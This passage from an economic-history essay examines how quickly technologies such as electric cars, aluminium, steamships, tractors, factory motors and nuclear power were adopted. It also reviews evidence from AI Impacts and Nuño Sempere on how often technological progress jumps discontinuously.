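The price of petrol can move the threshold just as abruptly. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that petrol prices in Australia rose by 34% during the energy crisis of 2026, and that electric car sales in April were nearly three times those of a year earlier. The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that sales between March and June roughly doubled from a year earlier in Australia, Brazil, India, South Korea and Viet Nam.

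Electric cars made up 24% of car sales worldwide in the first half of 2026, and the IEA expects 29% for the whole year. It expects their share in China to pass 60%, even though it forecasts no growth in the number sold there. The share is rising because total car sales in China have slumped, by more than 20% in the first half of the year. A new technology's market share can therefore rise solely because sales of the older one are falling.

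The world share of electric cars was about 10% in 2021 and 25% in 2025, so the ratio of electric to other cars tripled in four years. If it kept tripling every four years, the share would reach 50% in 2029 and 90% in 2037, about 16 years after it was 10%. In the IEA's scenarios, the share doesn't reach around 50% until 2035. The IEA's record on solar is a reason to suspect that this is too low, but the 29% expected for 2026 is already slightly below the curve that steady tripling would give.

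The mix of cars on the road changes much more slowly than the mix of new cars sold. At the end of 2025, only about 13% of China's cars and 5% of the world's were electric. Even in Norway, where almost nobody buys a new petrol car any more, the share was just over a third.

### Aluminium

Aluminium is the clearest case of a single invention abruptly cutting a cost. Chemists had been able to isolate the metal since the 1820s, but only by using other expensive metals to extract it from its compounds. In 1884, when builders put an aluminium tip on the Washington Monument, the metal cost about as much as silver. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a better way, which was to dissolve aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and separate out the metal with an electric current.

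The price of aluminium fell from around $12 a pound in the mid-1880s to under $1 by 1893, a twelvefold fall in about seven years. It had been about $17 in 1859, so it had previously been falling by little more than 1% a year. At that rate, a twelvefold fall would have taken about two centuries. The contrast is smaller if the trend starts in 1855, when aluminium cost over $100 a pound and an earlier process was just coming into use. The same fall would then have taken a little over thirty years.

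Aluminium did not then take over the metal industry. World output grew several hundredfold in fifteen years, but only to about 7,000 tonnes in 1900, when the world produced around 500,000 tonnes of copper. Aluminium did not overtake copper until the 1950s. The company that owned Hall's process had so much trouble finding customers that it began making cookware. Saucepans, power lines and aeroplanes each needed different alloys and designs, and few aeroplanes were built before the First World War. The timing of the new process was also lucky, because generators had only recently made large electric currents affordable.

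### Steamships

Steamships replaced sailing ships one route at a time. Steamers made up about 10% of British merchant tonnage in 1860, roughly fifty years after the first commercial steamboats, and did not reach 90% until around 1910.

Coal was the main obstacle because it cost money and took up cargo space. Suppose a ship can carry 3,000 tons of coal and cargo combined, and burns 0.2 tons of coal a mile. The table shows how much cargo it can carry without refuelling, both with this engine and with one that burns half as much coal.

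| Voyage | Cargo with the old engine | Cargo with the better engine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 2,800 tons | 2,900 tons | 4% |
| 3,000 miles | 2,400 tons | 2,700 tons | 13% |
| 10,000 miles | 1,000 tons | 2,000 tons | 100% |

The better engine makes much more difference on a long voyage than on a short one. As engines improved, the distance at which sail and steam cost the same therefore grew steadily, as The Geography of Transport Systems' *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* describes. According to *Coal and Canvas* (Kaukiainen, 2004), the longest route on which steam could compete in 1865 was the Mediterranean fruit trade, about 3,000 miles. Steamers took about another 25 years to win the long-distance trade in bulk cargo.

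Real steamers could refuel on the way, so distance affected their costs less than in the example. Kaukiainen cites estimates by the economic historian C. Knick Harley that, in the early 1870s, moving a million tons of cargo one mile by steamer cost £100 on a voyage of 1,000 miles, £111 on one of 5,000 and £114 on one of 10,000. If sailing ships had cost the same per mile on every route, steam would have needed to get only 12% cheaper after breaking even on the shortest of these voyages to break even on the longest. In practice, sailing ships probably cost less per mile on long voyages, because they spent a smaller share of their time in port, so steam would have had to get more than 12% cheaper.

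Steamships also had to compete with sailing ships whose hulls and rigging kept improving well into the late nineteenth century (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025, *From Sail to Steam*). Steam even created some work for sailing ships, which were often the cheapest way to send coal to distant refuelling stations. *The Collier Problem* quotes a claim that the shipping company P&O needed 170 sailing ships to supply 50 steamers.

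Steam offered speed in return. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues digitised records of nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915. In a simple comparison of similar voyages, steam cut travel time by 70%. But owners may have put steamers on the routes where they had most to gain. To allow for this, the researchers used the fact that better engines made steam more likely on long routes over time, regardless of trade on a particular route. They estimated a 61% reduction.

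A faster ship makes more trips with the same crew and hull. Wages and capital were about half of a steamer's costs, so its total cost per trip would have roughly doubled if its voyages had taken as long as a sailing ship's. Because steamers were faster, their share of tonnage understates their share of the work. They were about 41% of British tonnage in 1880, but if each ton of steamer did the work of three tons of sailing ship, which is probably a high estimate, they were already doing two-thirds of the work.

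Part of the change from sail to steam was sudden. The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and cut the voyage from London to Bombay by about 40%. Sailing ships could make little use of it because the winds in the Red Sea were unfavourable. The canal therefore made steam competitive on the routes to Asia years earlier than better engines alone would have.

### Tractors

The tractor also spread one use at a time, but because early models couldn't do some jobs, not because they were too expensive. American farmers began to buy tractors in large numbers after Ford launched the Fordson in 1917. According to Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2017), the Fordson could pull a plough or a grain harvester, but it sat too low to drive between rows of growing corn without destroying them. An engineer calculated in 1922 that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field work for grains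 such as wheat, but only 38% for row crops. A corn farm that could run entirely on five or six horses still needed four to six of them for the jobs a tractor couldn't do, so a tractor would have replaced one or two at most.

Manufacturers knew that a general-purpose tractor would have a large market, but they were slow to develop one. In 1921, executives at International Harvester voted to stop funding theirs, and it survived only because the firm's president had set money aside. It went on sale in 1925 as the Farmall. It had high clearance and adjustable wheels and could work in both corn and wheat.

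Gross compared more than a thousand Midwestern counties and found that between 1925 and 1930, a county with 30% of its farmland in wheat gained about 13 percentage points more in tractor ownership than one with no wheat, while corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940, corn added about 12 points and wheat almost none. In Iowa, at the centre of the Corn Belt, 29% of farms had a tractor in 1930 and 55% in 1940.

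The Corn Belt was therefore about a decade behind the Wheat Belt. Rinehart's (2026) testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, cites Gross for a lag of two decades, but Gross's figures show the corn states within two percentage points of the wheat states by 1940.

Nationally, the tractor took at least 35 years to spread from 10% to 90% of farms. Manuelli and Seshadri give another reason for this slow progress, arguing that tractors didn't pay for much of that time. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so rising wages made horses less attractive. Their model includes no delays from ignorance or lack of credit, yet the correlation between its predictions and the actual number of tractors from 1910 to 1960 is 0.99.

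That fit is less persuasive than it sounds, because almost any two series that rise over fifty years are highly correlated. Wages also can't explain why Iowa's farmers nearly doubled their use of tractors in the 1930s, when wages were low. Gross's account better explains that decade, while Manuelli and Seshadri's better explains the 1940s, when labour was scarce and tractors were changing less.

A lack of credit before the New Deal, the federal relief programme of the 1930s, probably doesn't explain why Corn Belt farmers were slow to buy tractors. By 1930, around 80% of Midwestern farms had a car and about 25% had a tractor, and many farmers had paid for the car in cash. Gross's results also held up after allowing for New Deal spending and farm debt.

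Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, describe a long period in which many farms used both horses and tractors. A count of farms with tractors therefore shows how many had begun to replace their horses, not how many had finished.

### Electric motors in factories

Factories adopted electricity long before they got most of the benefit. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. According to History News Network's summary of the paper, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after those stations opened.

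Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains why it took so long. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and thousands of belts and drip oilers needed constant attention.

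At first, factory owners replaced only the engine. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one electric motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This was worthwhile where water power was cheap but far away. In the next arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines. Owners could remove the shafts altogether only with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

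Steam still supplied around 80% of the power for machinery in 1900. Electricity overtook it by 1920 and reached 78% in 1929. Electricity's share probably took 35 to 40 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked, because a new building designed for unit drive might be much better but not by enough to justify demolishing the old one. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large power stations replaced generators in individual factories. The 1920s were also a good time to invest in new plant.

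For about thirty years before 1919, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. In the 1920s the rate rose to more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so a few inventions can't explain the change. Each year brought at least five years of progress at the old rate, which is a large increase in the growth rate but not clearly a discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year standard.

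David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electric power and more expensive labour. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better, with or without new motors. David and Wright also find that the industries that electrified most got more out of their capital, and that this link strengthened during the decade.

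*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, whose benefits grew as people installed it and then levelled off, with the dynamo, which led to further inventions such as the redesigned factory. The same power stations supplied lights and redesigned factories, but a workshop could install lights without moving its machines.

### Nuclear power

In the 1960s nuclear power seemed about to become cheaper than coal. The cost of building reactors in the United States was falling, and in 1963 a New Jersey power company ordered one because it expected to save money. Dozens of orders followed. Then costs began to rise. By the late 1970s American companies had stopped ordering reactors, and they cancelled many they had already ordered. Nuclear power levelled off at about a fifth of the country's electricity.

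AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* attributes the reversal to stricter safety regulation. It reports that nuclear power advocates think more reasonable rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, to 1960s levels. Regulation probably explains a good deal of the reversal, but high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt projects that took a decade to build.

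The early trend was weak evidence. AI Impacts fits its line to construction costs from only four years, 1963 to 1966. Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that a twenty-year forecast from four years of data has a typical error about twice that of one from twenty years of data. The early prices were also misleading, because General Electric and Westinghouse sold several of the first large plants at fixed prices far below the cost of building the plants.

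Nuclear power did spread quickly in France. The state power company built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and the nuclear share of French electricity rose from under 10% in 1977 to about 75% in 1990. France had little oil, gas or cheap coal, so it would accept a higher cost than the United States. One organisation also made the decision for the whole country.

### What separates fast cases from slow ones

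| Technology | Time before wide use | Threshold | Time from 10% to 90% | Jump in performance or cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital cameras | About 25 years | Good small prints at an affordable price | About 6 years (sales) | No |
| Electric cars in Norway | Over 20 years from the first lithium-ion batteries | Price after tax | About 10 years (sales) | No |
| Aluminium | About 60 years | Different for each use | No single market | Price fell over 90% in about 7 years |
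| Steamships | About 50 years | Coal burned per mile, different for each route | About 50 years (British tonnage) | No |
| Tractors | About 50 years from the first steam tractors | Ability to work in row crops, then wages | At least 35 years (farms) | New uses from 1925 |
| Factory motors | About 20 years | Cheap power and a new building | 35 to 40 years (power capacity) | Faster productivity growth in the 1920s |
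| Nuclear power | About 10 years | Cost of coal power | Never reached in the United States | Cost rose |

The two fast takeovers happened without a jump in performance or cost, and the one abrupt fall in cost did not lead to a fast takeover. A jump is therefore neither necessary for abrupt adoption nor enough to produce it. Seven cases can't establish a general rule, especially since they were picked to illustrate different patterns.

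How similar the buyers are seems to matter more. Most amateur photographers wanted the same small prints, and Norwegian car buyers all faced the same taxes. By contrast, shipowners had routes of many different lengths, and farmers had crops that needed different machines. The threshold model predicts this pattern, but here the differences are often between uses rather than between people, so a forecaster who asks only what the average buyer would pay will miss them.

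Adoption is also faster when nothing else has to change. Families could use a digital camera with the computer they already had, but factories had to be redesigned before electric motors brought much benefit. Rinehart, drawing on the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, suggests asking whether firms can add a technology to what they already do, and how much of their knowledge of existing methods they would have to give up.

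Needing several changes at once delays progress but can also make it more abrupt. Suppose a technology needs three separate improvements, and each has the same chance of arriving in any year, with an average wait of ten years. The average wait for all three is about 18 years, and the first two make little difference until the last one arrives. Something like this happened with optical fibre, according to AI Impacts. Most new generations of fibre needed one major change, but the fourth needed three. It came late, and capacity then rose unusually fast until it returned to its earlier trend.

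The lifespan of old equipment also limits how quickly a new technology can replace it. If factories last 40 years, going from 10% to 90% electric would take 32 years even if every new factory used electric motors from the same day. The actual change took close to that long. A film camera could last as long as a factory, but it was cheap enough that its owner could stop using it before it wore out.

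### The cases people forget

Histories of technology mostly describe winners. The surveys that give typical adoption times of 15 to 30 years cover innovations that did spread, so they can't show how likely a new one is to spread at all. Suppose that out of 100 promising technologies, 20 take over their markets and 80 stall. If historians write about 18 of the winners and 4 of the failures, someone judging by those histories would put the success rate at 82% instead of 20%.

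Magnetic bubble memory, now largely forgotten, stored data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film. It kept the data when the power was off and had no moving parts to wear out. Several large electronics companies were selling it by around 1980 and expected it to replace disks. It got better and cheaper, but disks and memory chips got cheaper faster, and most of those companies soon gave up on it. A chart of its cost alone would have looked much like that of a technology approaching its threshold for adoption, because it would not have shown that the threshold was falling faster than the cost.

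The way to avoid this problem is to choose the technologies before anyone knows what happened to them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright had reviewers check the list in 2002, they judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computing and communications, where costs had been falling steadily for decades, they judged that about 80% had.

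## How often performance itself jumps

Of the seven technologies compared above, only aluminium clearly jumped in cost or performance. AI Impacts tried to count jumps across a much wider range of measures, from the height of buildings to the firing rate of rifles.

### How AI Impacts chose and measured trends

AI Impacts' researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, according to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for steep graphs, and offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, as Discover reported. They then looked for measures that each technology should have affected and kept those with usable data. They excluded measures where a jump would be meaningless, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

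The researchers were deliberately looking for jumps, so their results are something like an upper limit on how often technologies jump. They can't show how often an ordinary technology does.

The researchers calculated how many years early each record came by assuming linear or exponential growth unless the trend was very clearly something else. They kept the old rate after a single jump and switched to a faster one only after two jumps in a row.

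Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them much easier to find in slow trends. A hundred years of progress is a sevenfold improvement at 2% a year, but an improvement by a factor of about 400 trillion at 40% a year. A technology that is already improving quickly can therefore hardly ever produce a large discontinuity by this measure, even if a sudden improvement matters a lot to its users.

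The method also produces some implausible results where data are thin, so the researchers judged separately whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. For example, Columbus's second voyage counts as a discontinuity of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts attributes this to chance, the crew's experience, and the second voyage having aimed for a destination that the first reached by accident.

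### Ten large jumps

The investigation covered 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, including 39 of at least a century. Only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can set records on several measures.

| Event | Measure | Change | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
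| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About five times any earlier ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Over a week to a matter of hours | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Much faster than the first cable | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | To about 25 miles | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 26 to 106 knots | 351 |
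| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly double | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 2 to 4,500 times TNT | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 300 to 10,000 knots | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 35 to 93 kelvin | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps made up about 14% of a trend's progress. The rest came in smaller steps or in jumps from trends too unclear to judge.

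The 32% covers whatever period the researchers examined for each trend, from a few years to thousands of years, so it is easy to misuse. The average trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which implies about a 2% chance of one in any twenty years. This may be too low for modern technology, since most of the jumps came after 1800, though better records could explain that. Grace found no obvious rise in the rate since 1800, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

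The data contain errors, as the researchers admit. For example, Grace gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about one mile, but the project's own table has a balloon at 7,280 metres (four and a half miles) in 1803. The gun fired a shell 25 miles up, which is a large jump from either figure. Grace would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events, which seems fair.

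### Hidden thresholds

Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, probably because a vehicle can't set a record until it can cross the whole ocean. A new technology can therefore improve for years on land without affecting the record.

Aircraft are the clearest case. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump. But early planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a nonstop Atlantic crossing was at least 1,600 miles or so. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown made that crossing in 1919, in a modified bomber, planes were about four times as fast as liners, so the Atlantic speed record reflected sixteen years of progress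 in aircraft all at once.

A simple model gives about the right size of jump. Suppose a new method starts out level with the old one, but a separate requirement keeps it out of the contest for T years. If the new method's speed grows at a logarithmic rate a and the old one's at a rate b, then:

jump on entry = e^((a − b)T)

Aircraft speed rose from 30 miles per hour in 1903 to 122 in 1919, which gives a = 0.088, or about 9% a year. Liners gained a little under 1% a year. Without any sudden advance in aircraft speed, the formula gives a factor of 3.5 over 16 years, close to the actual factor of four.

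Someone who tracked the range of aircraft could have predicted this jump fairly well, though watching only the liners would have given no warning of it. Louis Blériot flew the English Channel, about 22 miles, in 1909, and Roland Garros flew the Mediterranean, about 450 miles, in 1913. At that rate of growth, range would have reached 1,600 miles in about 1915, and planes were already faster than ships. The forecast would have been four years early, partly because of the war. People did expect a crossing. The Daily Mail had offered a large prize for one, and several teams were ready to compete for it when the war ended.

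Intercontinental missiles are an even neater example, because here the distance itself sets a minimum speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it moves like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, has to travel horizontally at:

u = √(gR/2)

where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this comes to about 7,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that a missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots to avoid a discontinuity of a century, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. A slow missile couldn't have set a modest record, because it would have fallen into the sea.

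The formula implies that Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944, which had a range of about 200 miles, had a horizontal speed of around 2,400 knots. That was about eight times the 288 knots averaged by the fastest plane to have crossed the Atlantic by 1945, and only the range of rockets kept them from beating the record. Anyone who knew this in 1945 could have predicted that the record would rise to at least 7,000 knots once rockets could cross the ocean, though the date would have been harder to guess. When the Soviet R-7 made its first successful test flight in 1957, the minimum time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

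Grace points out that a hidden threshold doesn't guarantee a jump. The new technology also has to improve faster than the old one while the barrier keeps it out. If aircraft had gained speed as quickly as rockets did, the first missile to cross the ocean would have been no great improvement.

The tractor faced a similar barrier in the Corn Belt until it could pass between the rows. In all these cases, the measure people cared about stayed flat while another rose steadily towards the level where it would matter.

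Adoption can lag well behind a jump in record performance. Companies did not begin to abandon transatlantic liner services until the 1950s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass transatlantic air travel from 1945 and gives a figure of 312,000 passengers for 1950. Speed had jumped a generation earlier, but passengers also needed planes that were safe, comfortable and affordable.

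The size of the jump made by the first transatlantic telegraph cable also depends on the measure. AI Impacts happened to choose the time to send a 140-character message, and by that measure the cable was equivalent to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable, which failed after about a month, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

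### Jumps from new physics

Before nuclear weapons, chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful over a thousand years. At roughly that rate, the further 2,250-fold increase to the first atomic bombs would have taken about seven thousand years, by AI Impacts' calculation. A different choice of trend still gives over three thousand years, so this jump, unlike the Great Eastern's, doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

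The jump to nuclear weapons seems to have happened mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical reactions, with little in between for engineers to work through step by step. A nuclear explosion also needs a certain minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction, but in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts doubts that this requirement directly caused the jump.

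Timing also mattered. In AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace argues that people discovered the bomb only after it was worth building. The United States tried to make one almost as soon as it realised it was feasible. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938 and the first bomb exploded in 1945, so people had less than seven years in which to extrapolate. Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms held enormous amounts of energy, which gave some idea of how large a jump might be, but not of whether or when it would come.

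AI Impacts puts the cost of the early atomic bombs at about $16,800 for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 including development. TNT itself cost around $10,500 a ton (all in 2014 dollars). The comparison favors TNT, because it covers only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb, and the TNT price dates from around 1920. Even so, there's no sign that cost-effectiveness jumped anywhere near as much as power did. Much later nuclear weapons may have cost only about $400 per ton of TNT replaced, so if nuclear explosions did become cheap, it happened after the first weapons were built.

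High-temperature superconductors also broke a trend because of new physics. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a critical temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which has to be below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years the record rose slowly to a little under 30 kelvin, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled out anything much higher.

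In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. The material was surprising, but the temperature was only moderately ahead of the trend, by 26 years. The following year a related ceramic, YBCO, reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) gives the previous rate of progress as 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, a discontinuity of 140 years.

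The best warning in this case was the first ceramic, which came only a year before the jump. The earlier trend covered a different class of materials, and the accepted theory was misleading. A forecaster could perhaps have known that a new class of materials might be much better, but could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

Other entries on the list owe less to technology than to someone wanting a very large object. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away, but it carried a small payload and couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that gunmakers could have built such a weapon earlier but hadn't thought it worthwhile. The altitude record rose because Germany had an unusual use for the gun, frightening Parisians, which nobody could have learned from a chart of artillery.

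### Famous inventions without a clear jump

An invention can be very important without causing a jump in the measure it is expected to improve. Penicillin is widely credited with the decline of syphilis in the United States, yet AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no jump in either deaths or cases equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. Deaths fell furthest ahead of trend in about 1940, by five years, before doctors had given penicillin to any patient. In June 1942, American supplies were only enough to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by around 80% over fifteen years, but the largest yearly fall was equal to only four years of earlier progress.

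Slow distribution of penicillin could hide a sudden improvement in treatment, so the researchers also compared the drug with the previous treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth. That combination cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, about the same as penicillin or slightly better. But it took around a year and could be dangerously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients got a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it.

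By these figures, the old treatment cured about 23 of every 100 people who started it, and penicillin about 85. The figures come from different trials, which may have defined a cure differently, but the difference is probably real. Penicillin was a big improvement because it was much easier to take. Even this may not have been a jump relative to the trend, because progress was already fast. The arsenic drug Salvarsan had begun to replace mercury as recently as 1910, and mercury killed many patients and often did not clearly help the rest.

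Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for separating cotton fibre from its seeds, has a similar reputation. In the standard account, it made American cotton profitable and so helped entrench slavery. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* reports that US cotton exports grew from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the end of the century.

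AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. This discontinuity is moderate and not robust. American cotton production was already growing fast and kept growing at much the same pace. The production figures start only in 1790, but earlier exports seem to fit the same curve, apart from an unusually low figure for 1790, so comparisons that start from that year overstate Whitney's effect.

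Users' behaviour suggests that Whitney's cotton gin was much better for some purposes and worse for others. Most plantations had one within five years, but the older foot-powered gin survived until the 1860s, partly because Whitney's machine damaged the fibre. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book supplied much of the data, describes the gin's history as one of continuity.

The evidence is poor, though. Most of the productivity figures are second-hand claims, and two earlier gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear as a jump of more than a thousand years of progress. AI Impacts suspects this is due to missing data, but the data on Whitney's gin could just as well be incomplete.

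### A list that was not chosen for jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, which other people had written for a different purpose. The technologies include aviation and radar, but also furniture, condoms and the portable gas stove. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the possible discontinuities were "big", equal to 24% of the 50 technologies.

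Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but the judgements are much rougher. Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and then decided whether its progress had been discontinuous, without measuring a trend. Sempere also acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them.

Sempere listed the MOSFET, a type of transistor invented in 1959 that made modern computer chips possible, as a possible big jump. In an online discussion, one critic replied that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that their advantages came from decades of further work. Another cited estimates by the economist William Nordhaus, which show that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after 1959. On that measure, which mattered most to most buyers, the MOSFET doesn't seem to have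 been a jump, though it may well be the reason the growth continued.

Some of Sempere's other entries would not count as jumps in performance by AI Impacts' definition. The list includes radar because it improved so fast during the Second World War, but it did so through several versions, each somewhat better than the last, which is a faster rate of progress. The petroleum industry is included because it took off in about 1850, which sounds more like a jump in adoption.

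A member of the AI Impacts team compared the two datasets and found eight technologies in both. Sempere marked seven of the eight as big. AI Impacts found three of the eight to be discontinuous, and all three were large and robust. If about three in seven of Sempere's twelve big jumps held up under closer study, around five would remain, or 10% of the 50 technologies. Sempere guessed that a third would hold up, which gives 8%. Eight shared cases is a very small sample, but an estimate that about one technology in ten has had a big jump at some point in its history so far is more believable than 24% or 32%.

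Sempere also estimated how long a big jump takes to happen. Excluding printing, the eleven technologies with one took 88 years on average to reach it, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. From this, Sempere estimated a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at some point, and 0.1% a year for technologies in general. The second figure matches AI Impacts' yearly rate, but partly by luck, since it depends on the guess that a third of the jumps would survive. The average also leaves out technologies whose jump is still to come, so it probably understates how long jumps take.

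One critic thought that such counts missed the point, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. The complaint is reasonable, because a few specialists may watch a number rise smoothly for decades while everyone else knows nothing about it until the results arrive. But their surprise comes from not following the trend, and anyone who wants to follow progress still needs to know whether there is usually a trend to watch.

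### Why features jump more often than overall value

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by what they measured. Some measured features, which are good to have but not the main point, such as the size of a ship. Others measured performance, which is closer to what the product is for, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Share of trends with a large one |
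|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features, such as the energy of a particle accelerator | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

An engineer can improve one feature of a product by giving up others. Brunel could build a ship five times as heavy as any other if he was willing to lose money on it, and the German army gave up accuracy and payload to get altitude from the Paris Gun. Raising a product's overall value this way is much harder, because whatever the engineer gives up counts against the total.

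A product's overall value also depends on many qualities, so an advance in one of them raises the total by much less. Suppose the value depends equally on ten qualities, so that doubling one multiplies the total by 2 to the power of a tenth, or 1.07. If each quality normally improves by 2% a year, the doubled quality is 35 years ahead of its trend, but the product as a whole is only three and a half years ahead. Solar panels got cheaper fairly smoothly for much the same reason.

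Jumps may also be rarer in measures that get more attention. If customers pay for value, people are rewarded for each small improvement in it, which leaves few large ones for a newcomer to make. The Atlantic speed record weakly supports this. While shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, the title for the fastest liner, records came often and in small steps. Airlines later seem to have cared less about the crossing record, and it moved in bigger steps. In 1979 a plane built in 1965 set a new record for subsonic airliners, apparently because the captain thought it was feasible.

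The difference between the categories is probably real, but it is less well established than the table suggests. Ship sizes and the heights of structures account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities, and a single pyramid or tower can count in several trends at once. Only six trends measured product performance. Data was hardest to find for measures of overall value, such as the cost-effectiveness of explosives, and explosives had no long price history from which to calculate a jump. There is also some evidence against the idea that simpler measures are more prone to jumps. Grace notes that the eight trends closest to basic physics, which depend on fewer parts than most products do, were not especially prone to them.

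### Why jumps often begin faster growth

In nearly every trend where progress sharply changed pace, at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. The hidden-threshold cases suggest why. When planes took the Atlantic record from ships, it began improving at the planes' faster pace. The jump and the faster growth had the same cause, since planes were ahead of ships in 1919 only because they had been improving more quickly.

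New methods also tend to have more room for improvement. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, but then improves very quickly. Korzekwa didn't check this rigorously, but it fits several of the trends. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by around half a percent a year until the 1940s, when flashes in argon gas set a new record. It then grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The superconducting temperature record has risen by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year since the ceramics arrived, but very unevenly. It rose from 35 to about 125 kelvin in two years, and was only a little above 130 five years later.

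Part of the link between sharp accelerations and jumps is arithmetic. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956, and by 129 a year afterwards. When progress speeds up eightfold, each year brings eight years' worth of progress at the old rate, so a gap of a year and a half between records produces a discontinuity of more than ten years. AI Impacts kept using the old rate until there had been two jumps in a row, so its method would almost always record a sharp acceleration as a jump.

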